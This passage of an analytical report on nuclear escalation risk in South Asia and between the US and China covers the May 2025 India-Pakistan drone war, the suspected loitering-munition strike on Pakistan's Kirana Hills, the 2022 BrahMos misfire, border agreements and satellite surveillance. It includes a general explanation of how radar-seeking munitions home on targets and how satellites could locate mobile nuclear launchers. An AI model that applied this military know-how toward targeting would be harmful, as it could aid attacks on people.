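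There is good evidence that drones helped keep the conflict restrained. Two nights of drone attacks across much of both countries killed very few people, while fire from older weapons along the Line of Control killed more than 50 over the four days. The Yiha-III drone's warhead is at most a tenth the size of a BrahMos missile's. No pilot came down on enemy soil, so neither government had a prisoner to avenge or bargain over. India's military had also planned to rely on drones and artillery on the first night, but politicians wanted a larger effect, which led to a more dangerous plan. Under the original plan, probably no jets would have been shot down.

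After the ceasefire, Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, explained the strikes of 10 May as a response to "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. The drones had done almost no damage, but they gave India a reason to hit air bases. Over the two nights of those attacks, India had also used its own drones to make the bases easier to hit. Drones also helped spread the fighting by making it cheap to attack dozens of places at once. Earlier crises had mostly stayed in or near Kashmir.

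Whether drones made the conflict more dangerous depends on what would have happened without them. Pakistan might have stopped on 7 May with its claim of downed jets, which would have been much safer than what happened. It might instead have sent aircraft the next day, as it did in 2019, or fired missiles immediately, and either would have been more dangerous. The record doesn't show which was most likely. The drones seem to have made each exchange less deadly but allowed more exchanges, and the extra exchanges led to the strikes on air bases.

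Sood credits the outcome mostly to the leaders and argues that they have managed escalation rather well in every crisis since 1999. The Stimson Center also found that both sides calibrated their actions carefully and that several moves surprised the opponent. That record is somewhat reassuring, but each of the last three crises escalated further than the one before, so past restraint is a weaker guide to the next one.

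### The build-up since, and the state of the telephone

Both militaries have bought drones heavily since the ceasefire. The Indian Army is running trials with eleven Indian manufacturers for 540 jet-powered loitering munitions that fly at about 450 km/h, according to Indian Defense News' *India's Drone Makers Race To Build A Home-Grown Kamikaze Fleet* (2026). The programme costs $220 million, or roughly $400,000 per drone, which makes these weapons closer to small cruise missiles than to the cheap quadcopters of the war in Ukraine. In August 2026 the defence ministry signed further contracts worth about $170 million for armed drones, according to CNA's *Geopolitics created the urgency*. India still depends on foreign parts. By industry estimates, it imports 80 to 90% of the flight controllers in its drones and an even larger share of the satellite-navigation modules.

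On 18 September 2026 a Turkish company, Pasifik Teknoloji, signed a three-year agreement to supply Pakistan with 100,000 small attack drones that pilots fly through a video headset, with provisions for local assembly. The former Indian general Syed Ata Hasnain sets out the terms in *Beyond Conventional War*. The package reportedly also includes 500 loitering munitions. Small drones like these usually fly a few tens of kilometres at most, so most of the 100,000 would matter along the Line of Control but very little to an air base at Sargodha or Delhi. The loitering munitions, and the rocket formations that Pakistan has created since the conflict, are more relevant to the kind of escalation seen in May 2025.

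Both countries now openly aim to use AI in their militaries. India has had a Defence AI Council since 2019, and Dawn expects the country to rely more on AI-assisted targeting and to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. In February 2026 Pakistan's air force completed Golden Eagle, an exercise that Khan describes as built around AI-enabled operations in which crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions. The exercise is better evidence of what the air force hopes to do than of how well its software would work against an enemy who is jamming it.

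The plans behind these purchases may matter more than the hardware. Dawn's review of military thinking a year after the conflict found both sides convinced that they can fight a limited conventional war without crossing the nuclear threshold, and that whoever strikes first will probably gain the decisive advantage. Modi has said that India will treat terrorism as an act of war and will no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them, so a future Indian first strike might include the military targets that India spared on 7 May 2025. More hopefully, the review also found that Pakistan seems to be strengthening its conventional forces rather than lowering its nuclear threshold, which would give it more ways to respond before it had to consider nuclear weapons. But better conventional missiles also give Pakistan the means to strike first.

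The next crisis may begin with a drone attack that nobody can trace. In November 2026 armed quadcopters killed two Pakistani soldiers in Balochistan, a province where separatists have fought the state for decades. Pakistan's army said that India finances and equips the attackers, an accusation India has rejected before. Infobae's *Pakistán denunció un ataque con drones que mató a dos soldados* (2026) cites a count of about 60 drone attacks by armed groups in Pakistan's two most violent provinces in the first half of 2026, up from 13 in the same months of 2025. Hasnain, by contrast, worries that cheap drones will reach the groups that Pakistan supports in Kashmir. Most scenarios for war between the two countries start with a militant attack on India followed by an Indian reprisal. Drones would let militants attack from further away, and India would capture fewer gunmen it could question about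 who sent them.

The two governments barely talk. When Indian border guards shot two Pakistanis on 2 October 2026, each foreign ministry summoned the other's chargé d'affaires to protest, according to The Straits Times' *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident*. However, Yousaf (2026), in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*, reported that serving officials from both foreign ministries had joined retired officers and politicians for unofficial talks in Sri Lanka in June 2026. The main purpose, according to Sri Lankan media, was to improve communication in a crisis. A diplomat who had attended earlier rounds thought Modi's government was not yet ready to act on the talks.

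A new hotline for drone incidents would be cheap to install, but it would be harder to persuade Pakistan that India would answer it, because India's former defence chief has publicly explained why India did not answer the old one.

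## The Indian drone and Pakistan's Kirana Hills

The Kirana Hills are in Pakistani Punjab, a few kilometres from Sargodha and its air base. Pakistan tested nuclear weapon designs there in the 1980s without setting off a nuclear explosion, and tunnels in the hills may now hold missiles or bombs. During the fighting of May 2025, an Indian loitering munition may have come down on one of the hills. The evidence consists of video of smoke, a mark on a satellite image and a retired general's inference.

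### A denial, then an inference

Local people filmed the smoke during the conflict, and social media users soon claimed that India had hit a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills. On 12 May 2025, two days after the ceasefire, a reporter asked Air Marshal A.K. Bharti about the claim. Bharti thanked the reporter for telling him that the hills housed a nuclear installation and said that India had not hit them, "whatever is there". The Tribune reported the denial in *Didn't hit Kirana Hills, not aware of what lies there*.

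The rumours continued as X users circulated a supposed Pakistani government bulletin confirming a radiation leak, which Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* showed was a forgery. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, then said it knew of no leak or release from any Pakistani nuclear facility, according to Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025). The agency did not address whether anything had hit the hills, and a small conventional warhead can strike a hillside without releasing radiation.

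On 25 August 2026 Anil Chauhan, who had retired as chief of defence staff in May, returned to the subject in his Delhi lecture on the conflict. He said that before striking Sargodha, India had sent many loitering munitions to look for radars in the area. Each could circle for about two hours. Hindustan Times' *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently* (2026) quotes him as saying, "if it doesn't find a target, it will come and hit somewhere". He said one of the munitions "must have come and hit one of those hills", and that this "could be one of the reasons" for the smoke in Pakistani pictures.

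Chauhan was inferring what had probably happened. In the published quotations, he mentions no flight record, video or wreckage. He also put the hills about 10 km north of Sargodha, but *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* (Kristensen, 2016) gives coordinates for the weapons complex that are about 8 km south of the air base. This mistake does not undermine his explanation, but it suggests that he was not describing an impact plotted on a map.

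Many headlines stated the inference as fact. NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) added that the drone was "likely" an Israeli-designed Harop, a model that Chauhan's quoted remarks do not name. The next day, The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) dropped "likely". Both headlines also called the site a nuclear facility, though no new evidence had appeared for that or for the drone's model. The Week kept to "may have hit", and Brut's *Operation Sindoor* (2026) warned readers that the story rested on Chauhan's account alone.

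Chauhan also said that Bharti had "rightly clarified that we did not target" the hills. But Bharti had said that India did not hit them, which is a different claim. The Tribune's *Former CDS's Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India's Operation Sindoor* (2026) called the new account a reversal.

Later that week a spokesman for Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) "categorically" rejected what he called self-contradictory and retrospective claims, and said that "no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure was compromised". Read literally, this does not rule out that a munition hit a bare slope. Pakistan has not said what caused the smoke.

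### How a radar-seeking munition works

A munition built to attack air-defence radars carries receive-only antennas. Its receiver compares the frequency, length and spacing of incoming radar pulses with a stored library of radar signals, so it can select a radar that guides missiles rather than, for example, one at a civil airport.

A common way to find the radar's direction is to compare its signal at two antennas. If the antennas are a distance d apart and the radar lies at an angle θ to one side, the wave travels an extra d sin θ to reach the further antenna. With antennas 10 cm apart and a radar 10° to one side, the extra distance is about 1.7 cm. For a radar with a 10 cm wavelength, that is about a sixth of a wave, a shift the receiver can measure. The munition turns until the shift disappears, which means the radar is straight ahead, and then dives. If the radar crew switches off in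 time, the munition can break off and resume circling.

The Harop gives its operator more control than the older Harpy. Harpy operators choose the search area and the types of radar before launch, and the software then finds and attacks a matching radar on its own. The Harop adds a camera and a radio link, so its operator can watch the picture, choose a target that is not transmitting, approve the attack and call it off during the dive. If jamming or terrain breaks the link, the operator loses this control and the weapon follows whatever instructions it received earlier.

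If a munition finds no target before its fuel runs low, its operator may be able, depending on the design, to make it self-destruct in the air or dive onto a chosen patch of empty ground. Chauhan's phrase "hit somewhere" suggests that India did neither. But the Tribune's later article says the weapons were designed to strike "a target or designated area anyway", which would mean that someone had chosen the place in advance. India has not said how it programmed them.

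How much India could know depends partly on the drone's model. If a Harop with a working link hit the hills, an operator probably watched, and India should have a recording. If it was a Harpy, or a Harop that had lost its link, Indian officers could only have guessed, which fits Chauhan's wording better. The two hours he mentioned are also well short of the Harop's advertised endurance, though the flight to Sargodha would have used some of it.

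A rough calculation shows that a stray munition could easily have hit the hills by chance. Suppose that ten munitions found no target and came down at random within 15 km of Sargodha, an area of about 700 square kilometres, and that the hills cover a tenth of it. The chance that at least one landed on the hills is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the tunnel entrances and missile garages, with a margin for blast, together take up 0.2 square kilometres, the chance that at least one landed there is about 0.3%. These inputs are illustrative, and the real number of munitions is secret, but the first chance would remain much higher than the second even if the inputs changed a lot.

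### What is in the hills, and whether India meant to hit them

The evidence that the site has a nuclear role comes mainly from satellite images. Kristensen counted ten garages for mobile missile launchers in the Sargodha complex. The garages are nearly twice as large as Pakistan's short-range launchers would need and better suited to its medium-range ones. He also identified several underground facilities and two large buildings that might be missile-handling halls, and thought nuclear bombs for the F-16s at Sargodha might be stored there. But the complex is also a large conventional munitions depot, and it has less of the infrastructure usually found at a missile base.

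*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) still lists handling weapons and missiles as only a potential use of the Kirana Hills. It quotes Samar Mubarakmand, who once ran Pakistan's missile development organisation, as saying in 2013 that Pakistan stores each warhead in three or four parts, each in a different location, and assembles it at the last moment. If that was still true in 2025, a hit on the hills might at worst have scattered radioactive material but could not have set off a nuclear explosion.

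A year before Chauhan spoke, Kristensen and colleagues had suggested that the explosion might have been unintentional, because both governments played it down. Others think it was deliberate. In July 2025 Damien Symon, an analyst of satellite images, posted an image of the impact on one side of a hill, with nothing of value close by and no damage to the more distant tunnels. He concluded that it must have been a warning, according to Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025). The retired Indian general Dhruv Katoch said in IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026) that the hills were hit "very, very accurately", whatever India intended, and that the United States took a serious interest in the war only afterwards.

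A stray munition would most probably leave a mark on a worthless slope, so Symon's image doesn't favour a warning over an accident. Nor can anyone judge the weapon's accuracy without knowing where it was aimed. Katoch's timing is also doubtful. Vice President Vance telephoned Modi on the evening of 9 May, and Chauhan places the munitions shortly before an air strike that he approved on the morning of 10 May, so the impact may well have come after the call. The hills have housed an air force radar, and a munition could also have detected its signal, turned towards it and then lost it. An accident seems the most likely explanation, but the public evidence would look much the same if India had fired a deniable warning.

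### The missile that India launched by mistake in 2022

On 9 March 2022, in peacetime, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flies at nearly three times the speed of sound. According to CISS, it took off from Sirsa, flew 124 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed at Mian Channu. Pakistan's air force detected it at 6:43 p.m., seven minutes before it hit the ground. It damaged some property but killed nobody, and Pakistan's military described it as unarmed.

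India at first blamed the launch on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but its court of inquiry held personnel responsible. In August 2022 the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. It later told the Delhi High Court that the crew had known the missiles' combat connectors were attached and had failed to stop the launch.

Pakistan's military announced the crash on 10 March. India admitted the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened, and had not used the military hotline to warn Pakistan. Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires and demanded a joint investigation, which never took place. Bloomberg reported the following week that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because its own first assessment suggested that something was wrong.

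The BrahMos launch was strictly an accident, since nobody with authority had decided to fire the missile. The impact at Kirana, if Chauhan is right about it, is harder to classify. The munition apparently worked as designed, and India had deliberately sent many like it to within about 10 km of a probable nuclear site, knowing that some might not find a target. India therefore accepted the risk that one would hit the hill, even though nobody chose to strike it. The Caravan objected to Chauhan's account on similar grounds, arguing that by blaming the weapon's unpredictable performance, he had exposed a danger of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

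### Two agreements that cover neither case

India and Pakistan signed the Agreement on the Prohibition of Attack against Nuclear Installations and Facilities on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in 1991. Each country must refrain from any action "aimed at" destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The definition covers reactors, plants that enrich uranium or make or reprocess fuel, and places that store significant quantities of radioactive material. Every January, the governments exchange lists that give each site's coordinates.

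A stray munition is not aimed at anything nuclear, so the accident Chauhan described would not breach the agreement. Even a deliberate warning shot into an empty slope might not breach it. The agreement also may not protect the hills at all. A depot of warhead parts could fall within the definition, but the lists are secret, and a government has reason not to give its rival the coordinates of its nuclear weapons. Bharti's claim not to know of any installation there would be odd if Pakistan had listed one, though he may have been joking.

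The second agreement, from 2007, covers accidents relating to nuclear weapons, and the two governments have renewed it at least twice. Each must notify the other immediately if such an accident could spread radioactive fallout or create a risk of nuclear war. This duty applies only to accidents involving nuclear weapons, although a conventional missile flying towards a nuclear-armed neighbour may also create a risk of nuclear war. Neither the BrahMos that crashed in 2022 nor the munition at Sargodha carried a nuclear warhead. A separate 2005 agreement requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles.

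If the 2007 agreement had covered conventional weapons, India would have had to telephone Pakistan on 9 March 2022, when Indian officers knew within minutes what had happened. The agreement would have helped less in May 2025, because India may not have known there was anything to report.

### What would have had to be different

The 2022 launch probably stayed harmless mainly because of its timing. India was not otherwise attacking, and a single missile made little sense as the start of a war. On the night of 9–10 May 2025, the same missile would have looked like part of the Indian attack, and Pakistan would not have believed any explanation from Delhi. But it would have added little to the attack, because Pakistan was already under fire from missiles of the same type. An accident would have been more dangerous during the lulls. On the evening of 8 May, when both sides were still using mainly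 drones, a stray BrahMos would have looked like a decision to move to heavier weapons. On the evening of 10 May, it would have looked as if India had broken the ceasefire.

Either incident could have turned out differently if it had caused more damage. The BrahMos crossed airspace that civil airliners use, and hitting one could have killed hundreds of people. At Kirana, the conventional ammunition may have been a greater danger than the tunnels. A loitering munition carries a warhead of a few tens of kilograms at most, which could not break into a deep tunnel but could set off shells or rocket motors stored in the open. Pakistani commanders would then have seen a very large explosion at a site linked to their nuclear forces during an Indian air campaign, and would have had to decide what it meant before anyone could inspect the ground.

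The meaning of such an explosion would also depend on the alert level. Pakistan probably stores its warheads apart from its launchers. In a crisis, trucks would bring them together, and the roads and garages around a base would matter far more than usual. Losing one launcher would barely reduce Pakistan's ability to retaliate, but losing it during a dispersal would suggest that India was tracking the nuclear force and had begun to destroy it. No public evidence shows that Pakistan was moving warheads at Sargodha in May 2025.

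CISS argues that the 2022 launch could have been catastrophic if AI had run Pakistan's early warning and air defences with the power to respond autonomously. This is true of a system that retaliates by itself, but there is no sign that Pakistan has one. Software that only shoots down incoming missiles would have destroyed a stray BrahMos over Pakistani soil without escalating anything. The more realistic worry is software that identifies objects and predicts their paths for officers. It might correctly predict an impact beside a nuclear site and label the event an attack on strategic forces. In 2022 somebody apparently suspected a mistake. A model trained on examples of attacks would have few accidents to learn from, so its designers would have to deliberately account for accidental launches.

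A phone call from Pakistan during the fighting might not have explained the smoke at Kirana. Bharti may have been sincere in denying that India had attacked the hills, since an air force that has lost contact with a munition does not know where it fell. An Indian officer answering the hotline on 10 May could have honestly given the same denial, even if Pakistani officers could see the crater.

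## India and China: two no-first-use states on a disputed border

Analysts usually think a nuclear war between India and China is less likely than one between India and Pakistan, even though China has more than three times as many nuclear warheads as India. The reasons for this view are still partly true: both governments promise not to use nuclear weapons first, both have traditionally stored most of their warheads apart from their missiles, and the border they dispute runs through mountains and high desert where few people live.

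The two countries fought a short war in 1962 and have never agreed on a border. Their troops face each other along the Line of Actual Control, which India says is 3,488 km long. The armies disagree about where the line runs, so both can send patrols up the same valley, each believing it is on its own side. China also claims nearly all of the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh, which it calls Zangnan.

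### Promises and distances

China repeated its no-first-use pledge in two white papers in 2025, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026). India couples its pledge with a threat of massive retaliation for any nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere (*Unpacking India's Evolving Nuclear Strategy Amidst Regional Threats*, The African, 2026). If each government believes the other, neither has to treat a border battle as the prelude to a nuclear strike.

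India's no-first-use promise would be harder to keep against China than against Pakistan, because India's conventional forces are weaker than China's. If Chinese troops were overrunning Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian prime minister would be tempted to use nuclear weapons first, as Pakistani leaders would be in a losing war with India. China could probably hold its side of the line without nuclear weapons, so it has little reason to break its own promise. The two governments have had few chances to question each other about these promises, because China does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state and has long avoided official talks with it on nuclear arms.

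The border is also much more remote for China than for India. Its middle section is about 350 km from Delhi, while no part of it is within 2,000 km of Beijing. Fighting there would alarm Indian leaders sooner. Distance does give both sides more warning than India and Pakistan have. The formula that gave a little over six minutes between Islamabad and Delhi gives about 15 for the 3,800 km between Beijing and Delhi, and about 11 for a missile fired at Delhi from 2,000 km away in western China. (Both figures are slightly low, because the formula ignores the curve of the Earth.)

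### Missiles in sealed tubes and at sea

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, about 20 more than a year earlier, compared with India's 190. They think China may have deployed up to 34 of its warheads with its forces. The US Defense Department has suggested that a few Chinese mobile missile units may now carry warheads during peacetime exercises, and American officials have said privately that a submarine on near-continuous patrol may also carry them. China seems to be building its readier forces mainly with the United States in mind, but India, as a neighbor, must also take them into account.

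India may be moving the same way. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* still describes the traditional arrangement, in which Indian warheads are stored separately, but the sealed canister is a reason to doubt it. A crew cannot fit a warhead to a canistered missile without opening the tube, and India's World cites an official video of a 2015 test of the long-range Agni-V in which the seal stayed intact until launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether some canisters already hold a missile with its warhead attached or whether India would have to open them at a depot before a war. A rival would no longer see trucks carrying warheads to launchers in a crisis, which removes one cause of alarm, but it would have to assume that every canister it saw was ready to fire.

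Separate storage makes even less sense at sea, since a submarine that had to return to port for its warheads could not guarantee retaliation. In 2018, Prime Minister Modi announced the first deterrence patrol of India's first missile submarine, INS Arihant. India commissioned its third, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026, according to Indian media cited in *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (Clarke, 2026). It has eight launch tubes, twice as many as either of the first two. The number of boats matters more, because a navy needs about three to keep one always on patrol while the others are in transit or under repair. India's fourth should enter service in 2027. SIPRI estimates, with "considerable uncertainty", that India now has 12 warheads at sea.

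Those 12 warheads probably do little to deter China. India's older submarine missile, the K-15, has a range of about 750 km, too short to reach any large Chinese city from the Bay of Bengal. The K-4 can fly 3,500 km, but it was still in testing when Clarke wrote. Even with the K-4, a submarine off India's main east-coast naval base could threaten Chongqing but not Beijing, which is about 4,000 km away. To threaten Beijing, it would have to sail to the northern end of the bay, which would give a hunter less water to search.

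For now, India relies mainly on its longer-range land missiles against China. Its total of 190 warheads overstates that force, since some are for aircraft and short-range missiles that could not reach eastern China. The Agni-V can reach it, and India tested that missile with multiple warheads in March 2024. Multiple warheads let a few launchers do more damage, but India also loses more warheads each time an enemy destroys a launcher.

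### Drones in thin air

Some army posts in Ladakh, at the western end of the line, stand at around 5,000 metres, where the air is about 40% thinner than at sea level. The power a small rotor drone needs to hover is proportional to the inverse square root of air density, so it needs about 30% more power there to carry the same load. The cold also weakens its battery. Armies still use drones there because the thin air and cold are harder on soldiers.

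Surveillance is the best-documented use. In 2021 India was flying Israeli-made drones from Missamari in Assam to watch the Tawang area and the Bum La pass, according to India Today NE's *India enhances surveillance along LAC in Arunachal*. DNA India's *Geotagging, smarter monitoring in Ladakh* reported that India has been building a round-the-clock surveillance network in Ladakh to reduce winter foot patrols. The Indian Army also plans to give every infantry battalion a drone platoon. Live Hindustan's *सेना प्रमुख ने अरुणाचल का दौरा किया* lists surveillance, combat, supply and casualty evacuation among the drones' tasks.

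There is much less public evidence of armed patrols along the line. Saalman lists a stealthy combat drone for each country, China's GJ-11 and India's Ghatak, but either could matter in a war without flying near the border. *చెబుతున్నదొకటి చేస్తున్నదొకటి!*, a column in the Telugu newspaper Sakshi, contrasts India's small fleet of medium-altitude drones with China's far larger programme, which includes the Jiu Tian, a large aircraft designed to release swarms of smaller ones. India's border police are preparing for attack from the air. Their chief, Shatrujeet Kapur, said in October 2026 that anyone standing in the open was now an easy target and that companies had begun building underground shelters at their posts. He also described drones as a way for a small country to challenge a big one, according to The Indian Express' *Weeks after India-China talks, ITBP chief says face-offs continue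 in Arunachal*.

Watching the border with drones instead of patrols should prevent some clashes, because soldiers who do not meet cannot fight. But soldiers also patrol to assert a claim to the ground, and a drone does this less convincingly than a platoon with a banner.

In late November 2017, an Indian army drone on a training flight lost contact with its ground station and crashed on the Chinese side of the border near Doklam. A 73-day stand-off between the two armies there had ended only that August, Business Standard noted. Indian troops at the Nathu La pass immediately told the Chinese army over their hotline, and the Chinese replied with the drone's location, according to Rediff's *China says Indian UAV 'crossed' LAC; India cites technical snag* (2017). China protested publicly on 7 December, about ten days after the crash according to sources cited in The Tribune. The South China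 Morning Post's *Indian drone crashes after entering Chinese airspace* reported that China's foreign ministry said India had violated Chinese territory and should stop its drone activity near the border. India answered that it was using the established procedures, and the two sides seem to have taken the matter no further.

India handled this better than the BrahMos launch of 2022, when it did not use its hotline to Pakistan. The drone was also an easier case because it was slow, it came down in a remote place, and nobody was fighting.

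### Rules written for soldiers and pilots

India and China have built up their border rules since 1993. A 1996 agreement forbids either army to open fire within two kilometres of the line and keeps combat aircraft, including reconnaissance aircraft, ten kilometres back from it. Under a 2005 protocol, reproduced in Outlook India's *Confidence Building Measures*, troops who meet face to face must stop, return to their bases, inform their headquarters and use no force. In 2013, after Chinese soldiers pitched tents in the Depsang area of Ladakh, the two governments agreed not to tail each other's patrols where they dispute the line (PA-X Peace Agreements Database, *Inter-State Border Defence Cooperation Agreement between India and China*). The same agreement, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, says they "may also consider" a hotline between their military headquarters. Rediff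 (2013) reported that the prime ministers' offices already had one.

On 15 June 2020 troops fought hand to hand in Ladakh's Galwan valley and 20 Indian soldiers died, according to ABP Live's *Fresh India-China Tension As Troops Face Off At LAC Near Arunachal Pradesh*. China later acknowledged that four of its own soldiers had died. The procedure for face-offs had failed completely. But the ban on opening fire held that night, and it is probably the main reason such a deadly fight did not become an artillery battle. The ban weakened afterwards. In September 2020 each army accused the other of firing warning shots, which would have been the first gunfire on the line in decades.

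The stand-off in Ladakh lasted until October 2024, when the two governments agreed to pull back from the remaining points of friction and began coordinating patrols. China kept building roads, helipads and gun positions near the line, according to Business Standard's *China expanding military infra along LAC despite Oct pact, diplomatic talks*. India has also been building on its side.

India's outgoing army chief said in June 2026 that the Indian and Chinese armies held more than 1,100 local meetings and exchanges a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Incorrect And Baseless* (2026). Late the same day, the Indian army denied reports of Chinese camps near Taksing, in Arunachal Pradesh. Within a month, troops from both sides were facing off there and at nearby Asaphila. The Indian Express' *India-China LAC face-off* cites reports of Chinese tents within 6–7 km of what India regards as the Line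 of Actual Control. India blamed Chinese troops for departing from established patrol patterns.

The governments responded with more talks. On 25 August 2026 they agreed to add two border hotlines and two meeting points for generals, according to Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026). The hotlines will serve the eastern and middle sections of the border. The two sides had decided a year earlier to hold generals' talks in those sections, as they already did in Ladakh, according to The Indian Express' *India, China to advance boundary talks for ‘early harvest’* (2026). Kapur nevertheless said in October that the face-offs were continuing. Hindustan Times' *India-China military commanders’ talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along LAC* reported that generals met again in the second week of November, for talks believed to have lasted more than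 a week. Li's *China-India border situation ‘remains generally stable’* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry called the border "generally stable" on 26 November while repeating its claim to Arunachal Pradesh. The talks have not settled who may patrol where, but defence sources have reported no violence.

These rules are hard to apply to drones. Under the 2005 protocol, either side may ask for a meeting within 48 hours of an alleged intrusion by the other's military aircraft, and the accused side then has four weeks to investigate and report. The text does not mention unmanned aircraft. The two armies could treat a drone as a military aircraft, as they nearly did in 2017, but a four-week investigation is slow if small drones cross several times a week. The protocol also requires permission before a military aircraft crosses the line, and a drone that has lost its link may cross before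 its operators can request it.

Other clauses raise similar doubts. A drone circling over Bum La, a pass on the line, would be well within the ten-kilometre zone where reconnaissance aircraft are barred, unless the armies have agreed to exempt it. A drone that follows a patrol from above arguably tails it. A soldier who shoots down a stray quadcopter near the line breaks the ban on opening fire even if nobody dies, though jamming it would not break that ban. The ban worked at Galwan because soldiers could fight with clubs instead of guns, but the operator of an armed drone has no similar substitute for its weapons.

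### What India builds against China, and what China gives Pakistan

Kristensen and Korda find that over the past decade India has put more of its resources into longer-range weapons that seem to be meant for China, though the rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences its planning. Pakistan has to plan against all of these weapons. India does not need the Agni-V's range to hit Pakistan, but the extra warheads the missile could carry threaten both neighbours. India's submarines threaten Karachi far more than any Chinese city as long as they carry the K-15 missile, even if India built them mainly because of China. Pakistan is developing its own multiple-warhead missile, the Ababeel, which has succeeded in only a few tests and reportedly failed another in August 2025.

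Indian planners have to consider that China and Pakistan might act together. China supplied 81% of Pakistan's arms imports between 2020 and 2024, and Pakistan used Chinese weapons in its May 2025 conflict with India. According to Outlook India's *China Dismisses Satellite Manoeuvre Claims During Pahalgam Terror Attack, Operation Sindoor*, a Chinese aircraft engineer has since described on state television how he gave technical support in Pakistan during the conflict. An Indian general alleged in July 2025 that China had also passed Pakistan live intelligence on Indian troop movements.

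In November 2026 Digantara, an Indian space-surveillance company, published further evidence from a study of 1,332 Chinese space objects. It identified 37 unusual manoeuvres in the second half of April 2025 that increased the number of passes over Pahalgam, the site of the attack that led to the conflict. Two satellites changed course within hours of the killings. On 10 and 11 May three others concentrated on the coast of Gujarat, which has Indian air and naval bases. China called the allegations "entirely unfounded".

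The manoeuvres are good evidence that China was watching, as any large power would when two nuclear-armed neighbours were close to war. They do not show that China gave Pakistan the pictures. Some Indian coverage treated one satellite's move six days before the attack as suspicious, but satellites change orbit for many reasons. Digantara also has a commercial interest in pointing out gaps in India's ability to track objects in space.

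*Built to watch India?* (The Week, 2026) reports that Pakistan launched six Earth-observation satellites in 16 months, nearly as many as in its entire earlier history, and that China helped with five of them. One follows an orbit that concentrates its coverage on Pakistan and northern India. Better images could calm Pakistan in a crisis by showing that Indian launchers had not moved, but they could also help Pakistan target those launchers.

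### Could China find India's missiles?

Digantara concluded that the 2025 conflict had exposed Indian military sites to "persistent space-based surveillance", Business Today reported in *3 Chinese satellites kept watch on Gujarat coast during Operation Sindoor*. China could use the same satellites to look for nuclear launchers. Gaofen-11, one of the satellites over Gujarat, can distinguish objects 0.8 metres across, so a 20-metre launcher would be about 25 pixels long in its images. Others pick up radar and radio signals.

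A mobile launcher survives by moving between satellite pictures. If it drives at 40 km/h and a satellite photographs it every two hours, it could be anywhere within 80 km by the next picture, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. With a picture every ten minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres. The area is proportional to the square of the time between pictures, so doubling the number of evenly spaced passes cuts it to a quarter. A real launcher also has to keep to roads, which makes the search easier. AI helps by searching the whole area before the launcher has moved on.

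India's leaders might feel exposed long before China could do this reliably, and might respond by keeping more warheads on missiles or building faster warning systems. Saalman finds that Indian officials say almost nothing about AI in their nuclear forces, but Indian analysts have considered the risk. In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, Patil warns that using AI in nuclear command and early warning makes false alarms and faulty judgements more likely. Some Chinese scholars are more hopeful. Saalman cites Tsinghua University researchers who argued in 2018 that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other, and that a state could still protect its missiles by hardening their silos.

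The case that India's force is safe enough rests partly on geography. India is large and has many roads, and monsoon cloud hides launchers from cameras for weeks, though not from radar satellites. Mountains and tunnels hide them from both. IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* reproduces satellite images of a fortified underground complex near Morki and of a new submarine base, INS Varsha, with nearly 30 tunnel entrances. Satellites can count the entrances but cannot see inside. However, an attacker who cannot reach the missiles may still be able to block the tunnel exits.

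China also needs its warheads to deter the United States. If a disarming attack on India had to hit, for illustration, 60 sites with two warheads each, it would use 120 warheads, almost a fifth of China's stockpile. If the attack missed even a few of the missiles that can reach eastern China, India could destroy several Chinese cities. It is hard to see why a Chinese leader would take that risk over a border dispute in which China is already the stronger side.

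Submarines would strengthen India's position most, once they carry the K-4 and one is always on patrol. If, very pessimistically, China had an even chance of finding every Indian launcher on land and a one-in-ten chance of tracking the submarine, its chance of finding everything would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If India sent its submarines out only occasionally, China could wait until all of them were in port, and the chance would return to 50%. If India instead sent one to sea when a crisis with China began, satellites watching the harbour would probably see it leave, and Pakistan would have to decide whether the submarine threatened Karachi.

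## The United States and China: Taiwan and the hunt for nuclear forces

A war between the United States and China would most likely be over Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people that China claims. Much of the fighting would take place at sea and in the air, where both militaries are adding unmanned systems. American forces would have conventional military reasons to hunt Chinese submarines and missile launchers. Some of these carry nuclear weapons, and China might not be able to tell which ones American forces were after.

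### A smaller arsenal that is growing quickly

According to SIPRI estimates reported in The News, the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, more than 1,700 of them deployed, while China has about 620. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, though it has stopped repeating an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) finds no evidence that China will match the United States, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

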